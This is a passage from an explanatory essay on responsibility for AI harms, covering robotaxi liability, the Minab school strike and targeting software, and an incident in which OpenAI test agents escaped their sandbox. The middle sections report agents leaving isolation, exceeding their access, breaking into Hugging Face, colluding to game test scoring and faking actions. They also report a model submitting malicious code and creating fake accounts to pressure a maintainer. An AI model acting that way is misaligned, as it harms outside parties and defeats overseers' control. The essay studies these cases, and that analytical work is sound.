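The record does matter for some other questions, such as whether the company was negligent. If a child runs out from behind a van and no careful driver could have stopped, evidence that the car reacts faster than people do would help the company's defense. But "better than the average driver" is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. The British Act requires the government's safety principles to aim higher, for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human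 drivers. The record should also influence the choice of sanction. If California had taken all of Waymo's cars off the road, many passengers would have gone back to human drivers and a higher risk of injury. The freeway order dealt with the dangerous situation and left the cars on city streets.

Making companies pay for every crash could drive safer cars off the market if the bill were high enough. But a robotaxi company with 82% fewer crashes would pay more in total than human drivers only if each crash cost it more than about 5.6 times as much (100 ÷ 18). Ordinary compensation is unlikely to differ by that much, even though companies have more money to pay claims than most drivers do, but punitive damages could make up the difference. Tesla's $200 million in punitive damages was almost five times its share of the compensation, so the appeals court's decision on that award will matter to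 carmakers with much better safety records than Autopilot's.

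## The Minab school strike and human approval of targets

The woman supervising Uber's test car could have seen Elaine Herzberg by looking up, but an officer who approves a missile strike from hundreds of miles away has to rely on information from analysts, databases and software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using an AI-enabled system to help choose their targets, but nobody has shown publicly that the system caused the strike.

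### The strike and the unpublished report

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show the school with separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

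President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, according to ProPublica. Shalev reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

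As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike (O'Connor, 2026). It opened the formal investigation in March, and investigators were to interview planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). They submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT blamed the delay since then on the need to examine failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). According to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News (2026), the report had been all but finished for months, and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Hegseth said on 20 October that there was "still an investigation ongoing" (Rupar, 2026).

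In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, not a building hit by a stray missile or by damage from the compound next door. This does not mean that anyone knew it was a school. The mission found recklessness and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House and the State Department both rejected it.

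### Maven's part in the campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines surveillance and other intelligence so commanders can find targets and assign weapons to them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month.

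Almost everything known about the cause of the strike comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists. In March they mostly pointed to outdated data. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* summarises a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as a military site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates that three sources later told CNN the Pentagon's target development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

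Reports disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on sources in March, says the early speculation about AI was wrong. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg in September cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline, like that of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), presents one reported cause as the whole explanation. The two accounts may be compatible, since people can make a mistake by leaving too much to a program that works as designed.

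It is not public whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it, or only displayed an entry that someone had made years earlier. Outdated entries can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after analysts got the location of the intended target wrong and the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

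Maven's accuracy figures do not settle the matter either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The data are old, and the difficulty at Minab was knowing how people were using a building. A database can record the wrong use even when every object in the image is labeled correctly.

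Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The government has also said in a court filing that it used xAI's model Grok for strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar's *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (2026). An official finding that AI contributed to the school strike would therefore not establish which company's AI was involved.

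### The final decision and the time to make it

Cooper has also insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news. That is probably true, but it shows only that a person acted last, not what that person knew, how long they had to decide or whether they could realistically have refused.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people approved targets, but if ten teams had divided the work equally and never paused, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is enough time to read a summary, but probably not to find out that it relies on an image from before 2016.

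This arithmetic leaves out the work done before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years. Someone may have studied the Minab compound for days. But the more checking is done in advance, the more the final approval depends on nothing having changed since. Officials also reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the attack, which left more files to update with little time left.

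Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also questioned whether hitting more targets faster brings victory closer. If it doesn't, the usual justification for hurried approval is weaker.

### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to exclude approval that is only a formality. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a precise definition with two conditions, which apply to the people and the machines together.

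The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by changing a fact. The system may produce a strike on a barracks, but it should no longer do so if the building becomes a school.

The building at Minab had become a school, but the strike went ahead. One error does not show that a system never tracks reasons, just as one misdiagnosis does not make a doctor incompetent. The reported cause is stronger evidence against the system, because a database entry that nobody rechecks will keep misleading everyone who uses it. But if CNN's sources are right, the software did respond to one relevant reason by warning that the intelligence was old, and the people using it carried on. The system as a whole would then have failed to track reasons mainly because of the people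 in it.

The second condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one of the people who designed or used it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what its effects may be, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

The officer who approved the strike surely knew that approving targets carries responsibility for deaths. Whether the officer could have known how old the data were depends on what was on the screen. If the warnings appeared there, the officer probably meets the tracing condition. If somebody else had cleared them earlier, the officer meets only half of it, and blaming that officer alone would create a moral crumple zone. The person who cleared the warnings would then be a better candidate for blame, as would any commander who knowingly set a pace that left no time for rechecking.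 Robert Sparrow's worry about weapons that choose their own targets fits this case poorly, because people approved this target. The Pentagon could settle much of this by disclosing in its report who saw the warnings and when.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when better evidence is available. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks while monitoring gauges. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had learned in training that the gauges were always correct.

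Automation bias affects professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
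|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the experts were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment closer to a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a simulated task, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. None of the participants were officers in a war. Training might improve on these results, though fatigue and pressure would worsen them.

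As the number of targets grows, so does the number of mistakes that officers approve. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are mistakes and officers catch 45.5% of them, the rate at which the most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice. Five or six of the ten mistakes in 1,000 targets would get through, as would about 70 of the 130 mistakes in 13,000 targets. The 1% is invented, and choosing targets differs from reading mammograms, but the example shows how officers could catch nearly half of all mistakes and still approve dozens of strikes like the one on the Minab school.

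Ben Green argues that such findings undermine governments' frequent reliance on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by legitimising flawed systems, because a government can adopt software that would otherwise be too unreliable to use on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. When an error gets through, the blame shifts from those who bought the software to the person overseeing it. Saying that humans approved the strike can similarly reassure the public, even if no one has measured how many bad targets those humans reject.

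Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Public review of a targeting system is hard to imagine in wartime, but a military could still test one. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons among real X-ray scans to measure how many their screeners miss. A military could similarly include known schools and clinics among the proposed targets in its exercises and count how many its officers approve.

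### When oversight works

The evidence does not justify giving up on human oversight. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used software that scored the risk to each child. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the risk without the score.

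Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found, in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), that people made fewer such errors when told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So oversight can work if reviewers have enough time, information that does not come from the system they are checking, the authority to refuse, and someone who will ask them about the result. A military may not have time for such a review when the target is a mobile missile launcher that may be gone in ten minutes, but it can delay a strike on a building.

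Suppose it takes an analyst two hours to obtain a recent image of a fixed site and check how people use it. Rechecking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 analysts. The Pentagon had weeks to prepare, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said it had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. Software could also have shortened the work. The Decoder mentions an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag discrepancies for a person to examine. A system that blocks the release of a target until someone has updated the evidence and signed for it is a stronger safeguard than a warning that users may dismiss.

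Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". A military that does not study the effects of its strikes cannot know whether its software or its reviewers are improving. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, so they don't get them.

### Whom the law could reach

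The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that such systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. The directive's special review by senior officials applies to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it would not have covered Maven as officials describe it. The directive also requires anyone who authorises the use of these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the laws of war. An officer who ignored this requirement could face discipline, but the directive is an internal rule and gives the families in Minab no legal claim.

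Command responsibility makes a military superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It therefore applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot be that subordinate, and an officer who made an honest mistake may have committed no crime.

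The UN mission's finding of recklessness is important because the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* (2003) that attacking civilians recklessly can count as attacking them wilfully. On that view, someone who knowingly ignored repeated warnings might be guilty of a war crime, and so might a superior who knew about it and let it continue. A commander who personally ordered officers to skip the checks could be directly liable for that order.

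The American military has taken a narrower view. After its aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, it disciplined 16 service members but denied that the attack was a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so any trial would most likely take place in an American military court. Such a court can also try people for dereliction of duty, for which simple neglect can be enough.

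A state can be responsible even if no guilty individual is found. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a country is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they violate the rules of war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. If so, the United States is responsible whether the fault lay with an analyst, a commander or a program. This means there is no responsibility gap at the state level, though there may be no court that can hear a claim. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran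 had brought that case under a 1955 treaty between the two countries, which the United States has since ended.

The families of that airliner's passengers also sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's computerised air-defence system. A US federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992, holding that people harmed in wartime combat cannot bring such claims against the military or its suppliers. If parents from Minab sued Palantir or Anthropic over the school strike, they would probably have to persuade an American court to depart from that ruling.

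## OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and harm nobody intended

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models got out of the isolated computers on which the tests ran, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for researchers and companies. Their instructions included nothing of the kind. Nobody approved the break-in, unlike the target at Minab, which an officer approved, whatever the software contributed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

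If nobody intended the harm and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be nobody to blame, which would make this case a responsibility gap. Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm depends on what OpenAI's staff had noticed in the two months before it happened.

### The break-in and the damage

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the most the models could do.

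Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they turned an internal software service into a message board and used it to collaborate on cheating. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task.

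OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test assigned scores, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. The agents were also wrong about the scoring, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found an answer. The break-in therefore could not have raised any agent's score. A forum that had closed its inquiry in July would have accepted the wrong explanation, which OpenAI seems to have given sincerely.

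According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

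The agents also used a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI has not named, and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Other people helped cause the break-in without meaning to. Some Hugging Face users had left login credentials exposed online. Hugging Face's software had flaws that nobody there knew about, and so did the product behind OpenAI's internal service. But none of these people started the test or could have stopped it.

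### Three warnings

OpenAI's accounts show that its staff had noticed something wrong on three occasions before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and there was internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The leaders who handled the July alert remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
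| 5 July | The software service had failed, and responders found an unauthorised user with full control of it | Staff took the service offline and blocked the known routes; the tests resumed on 7 July |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Two groups of staff had seen the message board before July, yet the leaders who dealt with the third warning did not know what it was or why it mattered. In the hospital story, the developer and the hospital each knew something the other needed, whereas here one company had all the facts and failed to connect them.

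OpenAI published a summary and the technical report on 26 August. In the summary, OpenAI concedes a failing by saying that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says "could have" instead, which means only that an earlier response was possible. Axios and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, both quoted the weaker wording.

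OpenAI also had monitoring software available that read its models' written reasoning and raised an alarm. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT made it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. That experiment does not settle what OpenAI should have done, because such protections, unlike monitoring, can defeat the purpose of measuring a model's full abilities.

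### Who told whom

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Delangue told CBS News that in such cases you think of states and hacker groups, not "a company like OpenAI". OpenAI got in touch the day after the disclosure, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

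On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. Forlini points out that the company did not know for about a week what its agents had done. Nobody could have held it to account during that week, because Hugging Face was looking for a criminal.

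Other companies' safeguards made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they blocked requests that contained the attacker's commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams.

### The outside assessment

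OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents behaved. The three spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers. They read about 1,300 transcripts, with a great deal of help from AI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

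OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the assessors' text. The assessors state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions, and they mark one place where OpenAI cut details of how the research model was trained. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* goes too far in objecting that nobody could call such an arrangement independent, since OpenAI could also refuse access next time. The assessors published the terms they worked under, and their account of the agents' motives corrected OpenAI's.

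The scope is a bigger problem because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the events in May, the company's own investigation and its plans for improvement. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain what 1,200 agents did but not why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, which matters far more for deciding whether anyone was to blame. In Bovens's terms, they received information and asked questions but had no mandate to judge OpenAI's conduct and no power to impose consequences.

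They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search the transcripts. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had faked, mostly as small tests of whether faking would work. A forum questioning a company about its agents may find that the agents have altered the evidence.

### What OpenAI has paid

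OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its files. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. It now requires monitoring for tests of its more capable models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expected its new controls to increase the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%.

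None of this money goes to Hugging Face. Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' records to researchers and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build defences against such attacks, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. These were requests, not a lawsuit. OpenAI's August summary mentions no such payment.

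California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit calls this a public nuisance and asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having intended the Hugging Face break-in. The suit also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

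OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar break-ins during their own tests. The comparison with other laboratories helps OpenAI only against a charge of being unusually careless. It also makes it harder for any of the laboratories to call the problem unforeseeable, if they all knew about it.

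### A British test with two bodies involved

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off.

If the maintainer had accepted the code and hundreds of companies had installed it, Anthropic could have said that it did not choose to connect the model to the internet, and the institute could have said that it did not train the model to deceive strangers. Both statements would have been true, like those of the employer and the software supplier in the hiring example. Someone who wanted a full explanation would have had to question both organizations, and might have found that each knew too little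 about the other's work. OpenAI made both decisions itself, so it could not blame anyone else.

Separating the roles also has the advantage of giving each body a reason to look closely at the other's part. OpenAI's outside assessors could examine only what the company had agreed to.

The tester can also be at fault. The people who decided to leave the internet connected usually examine other organisations' safety.

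### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

Headlines about "rogue" machines suggest, without argument, that nobody is to blame. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers this the wrong story and a distraction, according to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes similar criticism of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for comparing the groups of agents to civilisations, but argues that such metaphors help non-experts understand the danger.

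The philosophical case for a responsibility gap does not need metaphors of this kind. In his 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence that.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine has this control. The maker designs its behaviour, and an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect.
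3. A learning machine changes the rules it follows as it gains experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.
5. Nobody else has more control than they do, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society could avoid the gap only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic. He applied the argument to both blame and legal liability.

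The third premise is plausible if it concerns particular acts, since hardly anyone could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test assigned scores. But OpenAI influenced what the models learned. Its investigation found that a training run behind the research model had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which probably made them more likely to try again.

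The first premise is weaker because it ties control too closely to prediction. A zookeeper can't predict what a tiger will do next, but she controls it well enough if the cage holds. If she hears in May that the lock is loose and in June that the tiger has been out, she can't excuse an attack in July by saying that nobody knew which visitor it would bite. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the run on 27 June without predicting anything that followed.

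### Sparrow's aircraft

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender, and asked who could be responsible for the war crime.

The aircraft's programmers may have warned the military that it might choose the wrong targets, in which case whoever used it accepted the risk. If the aircraft really is autonomous, it can also make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The officer who sent it did not choose the target, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame her. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

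His conclusion is about what to do beforehand, which makes it more useful than an excuse afterwards. But it also casts doubt on one of his premises, because if an officer accepts the argument and launches the aircraft anyway, we can blame her for doing wrong even if she did not choose the target.

The part about the programmers applies only if they handed the risk to somebody else. Anthropic could try that argument against the British institute. OpenAI can't, because it trained the models, knew how they tended to behave and ran the test.

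### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that this debate treats several distinct problems as one. In a culpability gap, the problem that worried Matthias and Sparrow, nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain to others why the system acted as it did, and a public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from those who exercise power over them. A gap in active responsibility arises earlier, when the people who design and use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to carry it out.

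In the Hugging Face case, the agents had written down their reasoning, so OpenAI could explain a surprising amount and the gap in moral accountability was small. Public accountability is still in dispute, and California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

The clearest gap is in active responsibility. In June, it was up to whoever was on call to decide whether to pause an activity after a severe alert. After the incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

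### Replies, and what the warnings do to them

One reply to Matthias is that people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they could not foresee exactly how it would turn out, as a drunk driver can without knowing whom he will hit. This reply requires that the risk was known and not worth taking, so how strongly it applies to OpenAI depends on what staff knew at the time. If the agents had broken into Hugging Face in early May, OpenAI could have said that it had tested the isolated environment and had no reason to doubt it. Critics would have had to rely on the general knowledge that models cheat on tests, which OpenAI itself traces back a decade. By 7 July, staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service, so OpenAI knowingly took a risk when it restarted the tests without monitoring.

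The same facts make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, the defence that California's AB 316 leaves open to it. That argument would have been strong if the break-in had been the first sign of trouble.

It is less clear which people deserve the blame. The on-call staff may not have known what another team had seen in May, and the leaders in July may not have known what the on-call staff had found, so each could have a partial excuse. The second reply, that we can blame an organisation, is therefore important here. OpenAI had the information, even if no one person did, and it had the authority to stop. It seems to meet Christian List's conditions for responsible organisations, since it faced a significant choice and had the means to judge and control what it did. A company should not escape blame because one of its teams did not know what another was doing, when it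 was in charge of both. Blaming the company does not clear individuals, though, and nobody outside has yet established who advised what on 27 June, and why.

Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) argues that the people who build computer systems are morally entangled with what those systems do, and should take responsibility for the harm even if they do not deserve blame. Parents do something similar when they apologise and pay for a window that their small child has broken. Much of OpenAI's conduct after 20 July fits this description. The company owned up quickly, helped the victim and published a long explanation. By requesting computing power, Delangue is asking OpenAI to do more of this.

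Moral entanglement applies whether or not there were warnings, but when there were, it is too gentle a response. If the parents had watched the child throw stones for two months, the neighbours would want more than an apology and a cheque. A company that takes responsibility in general terms may also find it easier to avoid saying what it did wrong, so the difference between "should have" and "could have" matters.

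Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), doubts that a gap in blame would be much of a problem even if it existed. Suppose OpenAI's monitors had been running but missed the agents, nobody had seen the message board, and outside experts had approved the environment. If nobody had done anything wrong, it would be odd to regret having no one to blame. Hugging Face would still want compensation and a safer test next time, and it could have both without blaming anyone. Some victims might not fully agree with Königs, because being wronged feels different from being unlucky, but that feeling alone cannot make an innocent person guilty.

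The argument that we can be relaxed about gaps in blame hardly applies to this case, because people had ignored or misread specific warnings and can be blamed for that. The main difficulty is the older problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to decide how responsible each of them is.

### The accountability incompleteness theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace the philosophical argument with a mathematical one. They represent responsibility for an outcome as shares and require any legitimate way of dividing it to satisfy four axioms:

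- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is large enough to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a model that recommends treatments, a doctor reviews the recommendations, and her response changes what the diagnostic model does next. If her review had no effect on the models, the theorem would not apply.

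Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. An agent with fractions of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. The lowest score in the loop is *a*, and the loop has *n* members.

The proof starts with an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so by attributability nobody else gets a share. A preliminary result shows that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can then exceed 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, because *n*(1 − *a*) is then less than 1. The proof does not use non-vacuity, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge.

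| Members of the loop | Threshold (1 − 1/*n*) | Autonomy (*a*) | Largest share each | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With one person and one AI agent at an autonomy of 0.6, a fifth of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. Adding two members at the same level of autonomy removes this gap. This is strange because the problem of many hands usually gets worse as more people are involved.

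The arithmetic is correct, but the lemma that supplies the limit of 1 − *a* is wrong. An outcome that only the loop can affect either happens or doesn't. Whatever a member knows, the probabilities of these two possibilities must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. At an autonomy of 0.6, the lemma would limit both to 0.4. The mistake is to assume that an autonomous agent makes every outcome hard to foresee. If nine out of ten runs of a test end in an attempted escape, everyone can foresee an attempt, however independent the agents are.

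Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran 3,000 simulations, all of which agreed with the theorem. The simulations used the theorem's own formula to calculate the gap, so they could only confirm that the formula had been programmed correctly. Tibebu and Shemtaga present them as a check of internal consistency, not as evidence about real systems.

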